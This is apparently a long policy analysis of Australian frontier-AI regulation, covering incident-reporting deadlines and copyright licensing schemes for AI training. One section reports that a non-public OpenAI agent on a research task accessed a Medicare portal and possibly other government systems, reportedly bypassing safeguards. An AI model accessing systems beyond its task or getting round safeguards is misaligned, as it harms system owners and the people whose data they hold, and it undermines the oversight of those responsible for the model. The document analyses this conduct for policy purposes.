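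California's reporting duty is narrower in some ways. SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, has been in force since January 2026. It gives developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stolen weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A harmful answer counts only if it contributes to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than US$1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a deadline of 72 hours.

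Australia could copy the shorter deadline without copying California's emphasis on physical harm. If it copied that emphasis, companies would not have to report most thefts of model weights or most cases of a model entering someone else's computers.

### The OpenAI incident of June 2026

On 24 September, Australian time, Albanese disclosed in a speech to the United Nations that an OpenAI agent had accessed Australian government systems, including a portal for Medicare statistics. PM&C described the agent as a "non-public" model that had engaged in misaligned activity during an internet research task. Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). In eastern Australia, the access occurred early in the morning of 19 June.

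Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put together a timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released in November:

| Date in Australia | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, retrieves public and non-public data from the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past test and training runs |
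| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in an inbox for tip-offs from the public |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |

OpenAI therefore took 83 days to tell the Australian government, at least 29 of them after its security team had recorded the incident. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patient records. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese's more cautious statement that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage".

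Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026). He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. At the end of September, the government told departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

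The government released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them, but did not publish the findings. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) pointed out that accepting them did not create a reporting duty or set a start date. The duty would come from the legislation for frontier companies that Albanese promised the same day.

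The proposal for incident reporting was probably not a reaction to the breach, since the consultation paper came out about a day before the Prime Minister's office heard of it. But the breach shows why it matters when a reporting deadline starts. A 72-hour deadline starting on 19 June would have been useless, because OpenAI apparently did not yet know. If the deadline had started when the company recorded the breach internally, the report would have been due by 15 August at the latest. A company that doesn't review its old training runs won't find anything to report, so the law should also require monitoring.

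The government was also slow. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the AI Safety Institute learned of the incident about nine days after the email arrived. Companies should have one address for urgent reports, with someone monitoring it at night.

### Would the proposed rules have applied?

The September conditions would almost certainly not have applied to the OpenAI incident, even if they had already been law. They cover training in Australia, and OpenAI very likely trained and ran the model overseas, since it is an American company that was still unwilling in September to invest in Australian training centres.

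The duties announced in November would have been much more likely to apply, because OpenAI sells its products to Australians and would probably count as operating in the country. The model was not available to the public, so a company might argue that such a model was not part of its Australian operations. But the security duty that Xinhua reported begins during development, which suggests that the government wants to include unreleased models, and the bill should state that it does.

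California's law was already in force in June, but it probably did not require a report either. The breach injured nobody, and PM&C did not describe the model as deceiving OpenAI, although CNA reported that the model had bypassed safeguards. Any required report would have gone to officials in California, not Canberra. The Australian government is working with other countries on common standards for incident reports, which would be more useful if they required companies to notify the country whose systems were affected.

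Punishment is harder because computer crimes usually require that somebody intended the access or was reckless about it, and OpenAI has said the incident was unintentional. Bot Mutiny reported that the review called for options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia already has one for foreign bribery. A company is guilty if an employee or agent pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar offence for AI would let a court examine the company's precautions instead of looking for a person with criminal intent. The review also called on the government to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the new rules.

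### Regulating the site or the company

The incident supports the main objection to attaching safety conditions to training sites, which is that models trained elsewhere can do just as much harm in Australia. Strict conditions might make the problem worse by encouraging companies to train where Australian officials have no access.

The best reply is that a site gives the government leverage and information. A company with billions of dollars invested in Queensland has more to lose from a dispute with the government than one that only sells subscriptions to Australians. Officials can also inspect the site's security and interview its staff, and its electricity use may show them when a large training run is under way.

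But the meter cannot show what the model is learning or whether it has left its test environment. That evidence is in the company's records, which a regulator could demand from any company that wanted to sell in Australia, wherever it trained its models. Australia's leverage also depends on companies choosing to train there. Rules based on operating in the country would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as they took effect, while rules based on training would have no effect until someone built a large training cluster there.

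The government seems to have accepted much of this in November. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* describes the new duties as part of the Australian AI Standards legislation, so they may end up alongside the training conditions. According to EconoTimes, the government defines frontier AI companies only as developers of "the most technologically advanced models". Companies can't know whether the duties apply to them until that definition includes a numerical threshold or a test.

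Applying the incident and safety duties to companies that operate in Australia would also make the training conditions less likely to deter companies from training models there. OpenAI would have to report a rogue model whether it trained the model in Queensland or Texas, so it could not avoid the duty by training elsewhere. The conditions on training sites could then focus on the physical security of the model weights and the company's local investment.

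## The copyright pledge and the law it builds on

Support for creators, the remaining condition on AI training, differs from the others because most of the law it needs already exists. A company that copies an Australian novel in Sydney to train a model needs the copyright owner's permission. When Albanese promised in July that creators would keep ownership and control of their work, he was partly describing current law.

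### What the Copyright Act requires

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes a book or records a song, and usually lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The University of New England's *Copyright overview* lists the owner's exclusive rights, which include copying the work, publishing it, performing it in public and adapting it. Under section 36 of the *Copyright Act 1968*, anyone who does one of these things in Australia without the owner's licence infringes copyright, unless an exception applies. Copying a substantial part of a work is enough to infringe.

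The Act has more than 90 exceptions, according to the Queensland Law Handbook (2026), but most are narrow. The best known is fair dealing, which lets people copy for specific purposes: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, news reporting, legal proceedings and advice, and access for people with a disability. The United States has a broader rule, fair use, which lets a court excuse copying for any purpose if it considers the use fair. The Australian Law Reform Commission recommended fair use in 2014, but no Australian government has adopted it.

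### Where training makes copies

Training a language model on a novel can involve copying at five points:

1. The company downloads or scans the novel and stores it in a dataset.
2. Software cleans the text, removes duplicates and converts the words into numbers called tokens. Each stored version is another copy, even though nobody can read the tokens as a novel.
3. During training, chips load pieces of the text into memory. These copies are temporary.
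4. The finished weights may let the model reproduce passages that it met many times. Whether the weights therefore contain a copy is disputed. In November 2025 a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies.
5. If a user asks for a chapter and the model writes out several pages of it, the answer is a new copy.

An Australian developer could try to excuse the third step under section 43B of the Act, which allows temporary copies that are a necessary part of a technical process of using a work. But the section does not apply to copies made from an infringing copy, or from a foreign copy that would have infringed if made in Australia. A developer that builds its dataset without permission in the first step therefore cannot rely on section 43B in the third. Section 43A covers temporary copies made while sending or receiving a communication, such as the one a browser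 makes to display a web page. It would not cover a dataset that a company keeps for months.

A developer could also claim that training is research. To decide whether research copying is fair, a court considers how much the person copied, whether they could have bought the work at an ordinary price, and how the copying affects the work's market. A company that copies millions of whole books for a commercial product would probably lose on all three, though Australian courts do not appear to have ruled on this.

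AI companies can legally train on Australian content if they have a licence, as Attorney-General Rowland noted in Lawyers Weekly's *AI transforming our profession, A-G Rowland tells in-house lawyers*. Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) slightly overstated the restriction when it concluded that AI firms have been unable to train legally on this content.

### The exception the government refused

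In its August 2025 interim report, the Productivity Commission asked for views on a new fair dealing exception for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large collections of works. The exception would have let developers train models on copyright works without permission or payment, provided that their use was fair.

The government ruled this out on 26 October 2025. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, Rowland said the decision gave creators certainty, and told the technology and creative industries to find workable solutions together. The singer Kate Ceberano called the decision "a day to celebrate", according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Questions without notice* (2025). The Productivity Commission later recommended waiting three years before creating any exception for AI.

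Refusing the exception left the law unchanged and did not create a way for AI companies to license huge numbers of works from many thousands of owners. Rowland gave that problem to the Copyright and AI Reference Group, an advisory body that her predecessor, Mark Dreyfus, had announced in December 2023. About 80 organisations and individuals have taken part or asked to, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Reference Group (CAIRG)*, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, News Corp, music and authors' bodies, libraries and universities.

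In 2024 the group worked on how developers use copyright material and how much they should disclose about it. Google explained to members how it trains language models. In October 2025 Rowland gave the group three new priorities:

- whether to create a paid collective licensing system for AI or keep relying on voluntary licences
- how copyright applies to material that people make with AI
- how to make enforcement cheaper, perhaps through a small claims forum

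The department accepted written comments until December. In its *Response to CAIRG Copyright and AI Consultation Paper* (2025), the Copyright Agency, which collects payments for the copying of text and images, supported the government's position. It said it would raise the issue of compensation for past unauthorised use separately.

### The United States, Europe, Japan and Singapore

Matulionyte contrasted Australia, where developers have to pay for creators' content, with the United States, the European Union and Japan. These jurisdictions differ more clearly in whether owners can refuse to let developers use their work.

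| Place | Rule on copying for AI training | Can the owner refuse? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Needs a licence unless a narrow exception applies | Yes |
| United States | Legal if a court finds it to be fair use | Sometimes, but often only a lawsuit will settle it |
| European Union | Legal for anyone with lawful access, unless the owner has opted out | Yes, by opting out, except against research bodies and cultural institutions doing scientific research |
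| Japan | Legal for data analysis, unless it unreasonably harms the owner's interests | Not in general |
| Singapore | Legal for data analysis, including commercial analysis, by anyone with lawful access | No, and a contract cannot remove the exception |

American law is the least settled. In February 2025 a judge rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had copied a legal publisher's summaries of court decisions to build a competing product. In June another judge found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay US$1.5 billion, or about US$3,000 a book. The question was still before the courts in July 2026, when American publishers sued Google over the training of its Gemini models.

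In Europe, a copyright owner who does not opt out has in effect given permission. News/Media Alliance (2026), an American publishers' group that wrote to Albanese in October with other rights holders, said experience showed that opting out does not work. One difficulty is that a novelist can put a notice on her own website but not on a pirate site. Japan and Singapore give developers the most certainty and owners the least control.

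According to the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an alliance of creative industry groups, the governments of Britain, Chile, Colombia and Hong Kong all considered weakening copyright for AI training but decided against it.

### What the July pledge means

Albanese promised that the law would set out creators' ownership and control of their work "plain as day", including control over its price and value. Ownership means holding the legal rights to a work, while control ordinarily means deciding who may use it and on what terms, including the power to refuse.

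Copyright owners can control the price only if they can refuse permission. Suppose a publisher wants $500 for the right to train on a novel and an AI company offers $50. If the publisher can refuse, the company has to raise its offer or do without the book. If the law lets the company use the book anyway and a tribunal sets the fee at $80, the publisher gets paid but does not control the price. A statutory licence would work this way, so it is hard to reconcile with the pledge. Hamilton Locke's *No free pass for AI* lists it among the models under consideration.

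An opt-out is a less clear case. Under proposals that leaked in September, creators would have to "digitally protect" their work to keep it out of AI training. Those who did so would still have some control, but creators who had never heard of the rule, and the heirs of those who had died, would have much less than under the current Act.

For training inside Australia, the Act already gives copyright owners everything Albanese described. Bell (2026), a Melbourne lawyer, expected the new law to expressly prohibit unauthorised training. An express ban would stop developers from making arguments about temporary copies and research, but the gain would be modest because they would probably lose those arguments anyway.

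Copyright owners would gain more from changes that make their rights easier to enforce. A duty to disclose training data would help, because a songwriter cannot sue over a copy she does not know about. A low-cost forum for claims would also help, because a Federal Court case can cost far more than the licence fee for a single song. However, the Attorney-General's Department describes the proposed small claims forum as a way to deal with infringing AI outputs, so the forum might not hear complaints about training. Albanese promised neither change in the speech.

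### Whose control?

Albanese spoke mostly of artists, but artists often don't own the copyright in their work. A recorded song usually has separate copyrights in the music, the lyrics and the recording. If a singer has assigned the recording to her label, the label decides whether an AI company may train on it. If the label licenses 10,000 recordings for $2 million, or $200 each, a singer whose contract gives her 20% receives $40 per recording. She may hate the idea of a machine imitating her voice, but she cannot stop the deal unless her contract gives her a veto. A law that gave every singer a veto would provide "the artist's control", but it would also take away part of what labels have paid for, and the Constitution might require the Commonwealth to compensate them.

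News is similar. Under section 35 of the Act, a newspaper or magazine generally owns the copyright in what its employed journalists write for it. The journalist keeps only the rights to reproduce the article in a book and to make certain paper copies. Neither right covers AI training, so the publisher decides whether to allow it and at what price, unless the journalist's contract says otherwise. Freelancers normally own the copyright in their articles until they sign it away. Albanese said journalists must "retain" ownership, but most employed newspaper journalists do not own the rights that cover AI training.

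In March 2026 Parliament passed a scheme for "orphan works", whose authors cannot be found. It limits what an owner can claim from someone who searched diligently, kept a record of the search and gave clear notice of the use. An owner who turns up later can ask for reasonable payment, and a court can set terms for continued use or stop it (Mallesons, *Opening the archives*, 2026). According to a library body that Mallesons cites, unpublished orphan works make up as much as 70% of some Australian library collections.

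AI companies are unlikely to benefit from the scheme. According to MinterEllison's *Orphan works and remote learning*, the explanatory memorandum says the scheme is not meant for large-scale training, because each work needs its own search and notice. If a search took only ten minutes, a million works would take one person about 93 years of full-time work. An author who cannot be found to give permission therefore keeps control by default. The difference between permission and opting out matters most here, because an author who does not know that anyone is using her work cannot opt out.

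The pledge does even less for a novel already used to train a model overseas. Albanese said no company "should" train without the artist's control, which refers to future training. A developer cannot simply delete one novel from a finished model, because training spreads the novel's influence across billions of weights. The developer could retrain without the book, which is expensive, or pay for having used it. In *The PM has pledged to protect artists' copyright* (The Point, 2026), Alice Grundy of Australia Institute Press called the pledge hot air unless the government acts on past copying. The Atlantic had published a database in 2025 of works that AI companies had scraped, and Australian authors had found their books in it. Grundy suggested that the government negotiate a compensation agreement with the companies, and that the Copyright Agency could help run the payments.

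Even in Australia, copyright owners don't control facts, because copyright protects only the way information is expressed. In 2009 the High Court ruled that the company IceTV had not infringed Nine Network's copyright by using the times and titles of Nine's television programs. Similarly, if a newspaper reveals that a council rejected a data centre by seven votes to four, a chatbot can report the result in its own words. The newspaper could still object if the chatbot's developer copied the whole article to extract the vote. But it has no copyright claim over the chatbot's answer, even if readers stop visiting its website. The pledge therefore offers little to publishers whose main worry is losing readers.

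Much First Nations cultural knowledge is also outside copyright, as Morrow (2026) pointed out in *Australia's new copyright laws make AI companies pay*. A story that a community has told for many generations may have no individual author and no copyright left to own. A law that only restated copyright owners' rights would leave AI companies free to use such knowledge.

### Is training without control theft?

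After promising creators control of their work and its price, Albanese said: "Anything less, is theft." The argument behind that sentence seems to be:

1. A creative work is the property of the person who made it.
2. Using someone's property without their control is theft.
3. A company that trains a model on a work uses that work.
4. So training on a work without its creator's control is theft.

The first premise is mostly right as law, except for creators who have sold their rights or made the work for an employer. The Act calls copyright personal property. But copyright exists only because Parliament created it, as the NT Law Handbook's *Copyright* notes, and Parliament also decided when it ends and which uses are free. If Parliament allowed AI training, training would no longer infringe. Copyright's status as property therefore doesn't settle what Parliament should do. Creators can reply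 that they also have a moral claim, because the song would not exist without their work. That is a reason to give them rights, but it doesn't determine how far those rights should extend.

The second premise is the weakest, because copying a novel doesn't take it away from its author the way stealing a bicycle takes it from its owner. In Victoria, for example, theft requires an intention to deprive the owner permanently. In 1985 the US Supreme Court refused to treat unauthorised recordings of Elvis Presley as stolen goods under a federal law. Australia has criminal offences for serious copyright infringement, but they are separate from theft.

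The usual reply is that the company takes the licence fee and the owner's power to refuse, just as a person who sneaks onto a train owes the fare even though the train is still there. This is partly circular, because the owner loses a fee only if she was entitled to one, which is the point in dispute. A better reply, which avoids this problem, is that the company can use an owner's work to take her customers. For example, a composer might sell background music to video makers for $50 a track. If a company trains a model on her catalogue and sells similar tracks for 50 cents, she loses customers to a product that her own work helped to build. The Digital Creators Coalition makes this argument about models whose output competes with the works they learned from. It applies less well to a model that uses the same recordings to diagnose hearing problems.

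The objection to the third premise is that a model learns from books as a person does, and a novelist may owe nothing to the writers whose novels taught her about plot. But she can learn from novels without storing copies of them, and Australian law regulates the copying. A model can also reproduce passages it has memorised and serve millions of customers at once. A defender of AI training could answer that the stored copies are only a means of training the model, since nobody reads them, and that Japan is right to exempt this kind of copying. Which position is stronger depends largely on how often models replace the work of the people they learned from, and this probably varies between music, news and novels.

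"Anything less" would also cover Australian schools, which can copy books without asking, in return for payments that a tribunal can set. Authors do not control those prices, yet the government does not call the copying theft. Albanese could reasonably reply that an AI company might compete with a novelist, while a classroom does not. But his case would then depend on competition and commercial use, and a statutory licence for AI would be wrong only if those differences were large enough. He is still right, without the word "theft", that a company breaks the law if it copies works for training in Australia without a licence or an exception.

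### Why the place of copying matters

Each country's copyright law applies to what people do in that country. Treaties require most countries to protect foreign authors, but each country does so under its own rules. An American novelist can sue in Australia if a company copies her book in Sydney. If the copying happens in California, an Australian novelist generally has to rely on American law, which allows fair use. The copyright she gets automatically in Australia may not be enough to collect money in the United States. To share in Anthropic's US$1.5 billion settlement, for example, owners needed to have registered their books with the US Copyright Office in time.

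Australia's criminal offences stop at the border too. Section 132AB of the Act limits them to acts done in Australia.

It can be hard to prove where a company copied a work, because copying in Australia and copying overseas look the same from outside the company. If engineers in Sydney scan 5,000 books and send the files to Oregon, the scans are copies made in Australia and the copyright owners can sue over them. If an automated program in Oregon downloads the same books from a foreign website, the owners may have no Australian claim.

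An owner could instead challenge the import of the model into Australia. ALACC's *Infringement of copyright* notes that importing an article for sale can infringe copyright if making it in Australia would have infringed. But a court would have to accept that the model's weights are an infringing copy. Getty Images made a similar argument in London against Stability AI, the developer of an image generator. It dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the trial judge rejected its claim about importing the model, because the model did not store Getty's pictures. Australian judges would not have to follow that decision.

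Grundy suggested that the government sue an AI company on behalf of creators, as it was suing the manufacturer 3M over chemical pollution. This would spare creators the cost of suing, but it wouldn't solve the legal problem of where the copying took place. Generally, only the copyright owner or an exclusive licensee can sue for infringement. The government could therefore sue over its own reports, but authors would have to bring the claims over their novels, though the government could pay for a test case.

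Parliament could regulate training done overseas by setting conditions on the sale of models in Australia. The European Union expects developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe to respect European opt-outs wherever they train. A similar Australian law might require a company to show that it had licensed the Australian works used to train any model it sold in the country. This would go much further than restating who owns a song, and some companies might withhold their models from Australians. Albanese did not say whether he meant a law of this kind or only a restatement of ownership.

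### Creators' first responses

Creators' groups were worried in the weeks before the speech, and musicians protested at Parliament House after reports in June that the government was again considering allowing AI training without permission. Mark Seymour of the band Hunters & Collectors said he essentially owned the songs he had written and recorded, so the law required his permission first (Jenke, 2026, *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*).

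They therefore took the July pledge as a promise that they could still refuse permission. Annabelle Herd, who runs the record industry body ARIA, said artists would control what their work was worth, "not the Government and not a technology company". That would rule out a price set by a tribunal. Dean Ormston of APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, welcomed the Office of AI and said AI companies must seek permission and pay. The Australian Writers' Guild wanted a framework based on consent, credit and compensation, although Albanese had not mentioned credit.

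Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors praised the government's consistency but complained that AI companies were using data centre investment as leverage to lobby in Canberra instead of negotiating with creators. News Corp's Australian chairman, Michael Miller, urged the government to move fast, as AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) reported.

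Herd said licensing deals were already being signed around the world and told AI companies to sign them without delay. Record labels and large publishers are in the best position to negotiate these deals because they own thousands of works and employ lawyers. Bell asked whether smaller creators would have any real bargaining power. A poet with two books can refuse an AI company's offer, but she has little bargaining power because the company loses almost nothing by going without her poems.

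## What AI companies asked for, and the licensing schemes under consideration

In early July 2026, a week before Albanese's speech, AI companies offered to pay into a fund for creators every year and invest tens of billions of dollars in data centres. In return, they asked the government for the text and data mining exception that Rowland had ruled out the previous October. *AI companies’ pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) compared the payments to a subscription.

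David Pocock, an independent senator, said a similar proposal was before cabinet, under which the companies would invest at least $50 billion in data centres and pay creators about $350 million a year. He called it "the ultimate dirty deal". The government said his description was inaccurate.

On 13 July the government released a briefing note that Treasury had written for Jim Chalmers before he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in April. Anthropic was considering spending US$15 billion (A$21.6 billion), according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). Treasury described the investment as "contingent on clarity of copyright settings", but this was not a public statement by Anthropic. Amodei had asked for the meeting to discuss barriers to training, "particularly copyright reform", according to Deccan Chronicle's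 *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow*.

Treasury recorded that Anthropic had not asked for an outright exemption. The company wanted to know what it would owe copyright owners, including the "long tail" of small owners who are hard to find and license one by one. This is compatible with the reports about the fund, since an exemption that a company pays for is not an outright one. But "clarity" is an odd word for the request, since the law already fairly clearly requires permission.

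Guardian Australia's *AI companies want to water down Australia’s copyright laws* reported that Labor was split over how far, if at all, the government should bend to big technology companies. Rowland maintained that the government would not weaken copyright, while Charlton, who had the job of attracting AI investment, had said that copyright law wasn't working in the AI age. Hamilton Locke reported that Ayres called the situation "a stalemate if there's not leadership from government". Albanese's promise on 15 July that creators would control their work and its price seemed to be a victory for Rowland's position.

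### The September leak and the letters

On 15 September, Pocock tabled screenshots in the Senate of a confidential government consultation document, "AI on Australian Terms". The document contained two proposals, Information Age reported. Under the first, an AI company that had made financial deals with enough rights holders could train on any other Australian material that its owners had not protected. Under the second, an AI company would sign deals with collecting societies and similar bodies, and these deals would also cover creators in the same industry who were not members.

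Either way, creators who wanted to stay out would have to "digitally protect" their work. The document listed control and compensation among its key principles, along with certainty for everyone, "including AI companies". Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, called the proposals "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and payment.

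Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's head of global policy, met Australian officials that week. She told The Australian that the company was not ready to discuss local training if talks "can't get through the gating problem of the copyright barriers". The journalists' and performers' union, MEAA, criticised the government for meeting senior OpenAI and Anthropic executives days after the leak, according to VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026).

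Two coalitions of rights holders then wrote to Albanese. On 19 October, News/Media Alliance (2026) and more than 60 other signatories, nearly all of them foreign, objected to giving AI companies a "safe harbour" (protection from being sued for infringement) if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. On 2 November, the Digital Creators Coalition (2026) objected to statutory licences, extended collective licences and licensing quotas. Foreign groups have a direct interest because a company training AI in Queensland would copy American novels and British songs as well as Australian ones.

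The government was apparently still considering a safe harbour as of November. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reported that Anthropic told Parliament's AI committee it understood the government was considering "some sort of conditional approval". Anthropic described this as "close to a form of statutory authorisation with conditions attached".

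### Five ways to license AI training

The Attorney-General's Department began in late 2025 with three options: voluntary licences, a statutory licence, and a scheme run by collecting societies (Milicevic and Giles 2025, in *Copyright and AI*). The July offer and the September leak added the two kinds of safe harbour.

| Scheme | Who can refuse | Who sets the price | Who gets paid | Owners who never respond |
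| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary licence | Every owner | The owner and the company | Owners who sign | The company can't use their work |
| Statutory licence | Nobody | A collecting society and the company, or a tribunal if they disagree | Owners the society can find | The company uses their work and the society holds their money |
| Extended collective licence | Owners who opt out | A collecting society and the company | Members and non-members | The company uses their work and the society holds their money |
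| Safe harbour for payments into a fund | Nobody, unless the law adds an opt-out | The government and the companies | Whoever qualifies under the fund's rules | The company uses their work, and they may get nothing |
| Safe harbour for a set number of deals | Owners who opt out | The company and the owners it chooses | Owners with a deal | The company uses their work for free |

The differences are easier to see with one author. Suppose a novelist in Hobart has written three novels and kept the right to license them for AI training. She wants $1,000 for each. The company thinks each is worth $200. (All the prices in her case are invented.)

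A **voluntary licence** is the present system. The company finds the novelist, they negotiate, and it can copy her books only if they agree. In this example they don't agree, so she earns nothing and the company can't use her books for training in Australia.

She could also let a collecting society negotiate for her. The society would offer the company thousands of books at once, deduct its costs from the fee and pay its members the rest (Dundas Lawyers). Joining would give her less control over price, partly because the Copyright Tribunal can already review the fees that collecting societies charge. But if the society asked $300 a book, she could still choose whether to join, so both forms of voluntary licensing fit the July promise.

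Under a **statutory licence**, Parliament would allow any company to copy published works for training if it notified a collecting society, reported what it used and paid a fee. If the society and the company could not agree on the fee, the Copyright Tribunal would set it. The tribunal would probably ask what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed to, which is hard to work out when most AI deals are secret. It would also have to choose a basis for the fee. Charging per book would favour poets, while charging per word would favour writers of long novels. If the fee were a share of the company's revenue, there would still be the question of how to divide the money.

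If the fee were $200 a novel and the society kept 15% for its costs, the novelist would receive $510 for the three. She couldn't refuse the licence, even if she hated AI, so the scheme would pay her without giving her the promised control, including control over price.

The Nordic countries have used the **extended collective licence** since the 1960s, originally for broadcasting. A society must first show that it represents a substantial share of the authors in its field. It then negotiates with the company and can turn down a bad offer. Once they agree, the law extends the licence to cover authors who never joined, who get the same pay as members and can opt out.

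If the society gets $300 a novel, the Hobart novelist is entitled to $765 after the same deduction, whether or not she is a member. She can withdraw her books if she thinks this is too little. If she never hears about the deal, the company uses her books, and the society typically holds her money for some years in case she claims it.

How much control this gives her depends on how easy it is to leave. If she can send the society one email before training starts, she has most of the power Albanese promised, although she has to act to use it. She has much less if she must "digitally protect" every copy, because she doesn't control every website that has one.

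Under a **safe harbour for payments into a fund**, the companies would pay an agreed amount every year, Parliament would protect them from infringement claims, and a public or industry body would distribute the money. The novelist's income would depend on the distribution rules and might be unrelated to whether a company had used her books.

If the fund received Pocock's $350 million a year and split it equally among 50,000 Australian creators, she would get $7,000 a year, more than the $3,000 she originally wanted. If it split the money equally among 10 million Australian and foreign works, she would get $105. If it gave grants for new projects, she might get nothing. Josephine Johnston, who runs the Copyright Agency, objected that the fund would put creators' rights "at the whim of future governments' priorities and the tech sector largesse". I think that is the main weakness. Creators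 who have lost the right to refuse have little to bargain with when the government or the companies want to cut the fund, so the scheme fails the July test even if it pays well in its first year.

**Safe harbour for a set number of deals.** If the government required 25 deals, a company could sign with the 25 publishers, record labels and news groups that offered the best value, then train on any other work its owner had not protected. The Hobart novelist, whose small publisher is not among the 25, would receive no payment whether or not she opted out, though opting out might keep her books from being used.

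The quota would also weaken the bargaining position of the owners who did get deals. If 100 catalogue owners compete for 25 places, each has a reason to accept a low price, because the company may be able to use the other 75 catalogues for free. A quota based on a share of each industry's works, such as 80% of commercially published novels, would make it harder to leave out most owners. The leaked proposal, as Information Age described it, required only "enough" deals. Of the five schemes, this one is the furthest from what Albanese promised, unless the quota is very high and opting out is easy.

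### The case for changing the law

The companies' best practical argument is that a licence can cost more to arrange than the work is worth to them. If licensing a novel takes $300 in staff and legal time and the novel is worth only $200 to the company, the company won't license it, even if the author would gladly accept $50. Books are easier to license than most works because they usually have a publisher and a title page, but almost every blog post, photograph and forum comment also has a copyright owner. If a company spent one hour on each of five million owners, it would need about 2,800 people for a year. Collecting societies can reduce this cost, but only for owners who have joined one.

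The Strategist gave a different reason why the companies have not simply bought licences. It argued that paying for an Australian licence would concede that a market for training data exists, and that this, rather than the price, is the problem. American courts consider the effect on the market for a work when they decide whether copying is fair use, so an Australian deal might cost a company far more in an American lawsuit. On this view, a fund is attractive because a company can pay creators without admitting that it needed a licence. A statutory licence might serve the same purpose, since a company could say it was only obeying Australian law.

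This argument is weaker now that AI companies have signed licences with large publishers elsewhere, as OpenAI did with News Corp in 2024. One more deal in Australia would probably not set a precedent that those deals had not. The argument may still apply to small copyright owners, whom the companies have mostly not paid except in settlements.

The argument that training will go elsewhere is stronger than creators' groups usually admit. The Hobart novelist's right to refuse does not keep her books out of models trained overseas. A statutory licence would pay her $510 and take away that right, which has done little for her so far.

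But none of these schemes would make a company pay for training overseas unless the law also covered models sold in Australia. A company would train in Australia and pay for a licence only if training there was worth more to it than the licence cost, so the government can't promise both a fair price for creators and that companies will train there. Pocock's $350 million a year would be a plausible offer only if several large companies shared the cost or expected to benefit greatly from Australian land and power.

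### The case for leaving the market alone

Rights holders reply that the companies have not tried to buy licences. APRA AMCOS, the music licensing body, told the parliamentary committee that no major AI platform had asked it for a licence in four years. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, said, "Tell us what you need and we'll negotiate a price." This weakens the companies' claim that licensing is unworkable, at least for music, where one body already represents most songwriters.

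The same fact also suggests that Australia does not yet have much of a market for training licences. The Digital Creators Coalition relies partly on evidence from abroad, including a statement by Nasscom, India's technology industry association. Nasscom cited the US Copyright Office's finding that a licensing market was developing, and told the Indian government that legislation might displace deals that were "quietly working". Nasscom's statement is useful evidence because technology companies, unlike publishers, might have been expected to want a compulsory licence. India considered a compulsory licence in early 2026 but did not go ahead after opposition from creators, the technology industry and the US government.

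A compulsory scheme could also destroy the existing market for negotiated licences. If a tribunal sets the fee at $200, no company will pay more. With fewer negotiated deals, the tribunal would have less evidence of what works are worth. An extended collective licence does less damage, because an author whose work is valuable can withdraw and negotiate alone.

The Coalition also argued that AI companies need a steady supply of good new writing and music, and would be worse off if nobody could afford to produce it. This is probably true of the industry as a whole, but each company would prefer its rivals to pay. That is a reason to make companies pay, but not necessarily to let authors refuse the use of their work.

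The News/Media Alliance worried that companies could use Australia to "launder infringement worldwide". A publisher that had refused a licence in London could not stop a company from copying its work in Queensland if Australian law allowed it. Rod Sims, the former head of the competition regulator (the ACCC), similarly said the proposals could turn Australia into a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies. The Digital Creators Coalition warned that the European Union and the United States might ban imports of models trained under such rules. Such bans seem unlikely for now, because American law is unsettled and a British judge rejected Getty's import claim.

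Sims wanted the companies to negotiate licences or face court action, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). He had helped write the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, which pressed Google and Facebook to pay for news. Under the code, if a designated platform and a publisher cannot agree, each makes a final offer and an arbitrator picks one. This discourages extreme offers, which the arbitrator will probably reject. A similar code could help the music industry and large publishers. It would do less for the Hobart novelist, who would need a society to bargain for her, and an arbitrator could still set a price she disliked.

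### The three-step test

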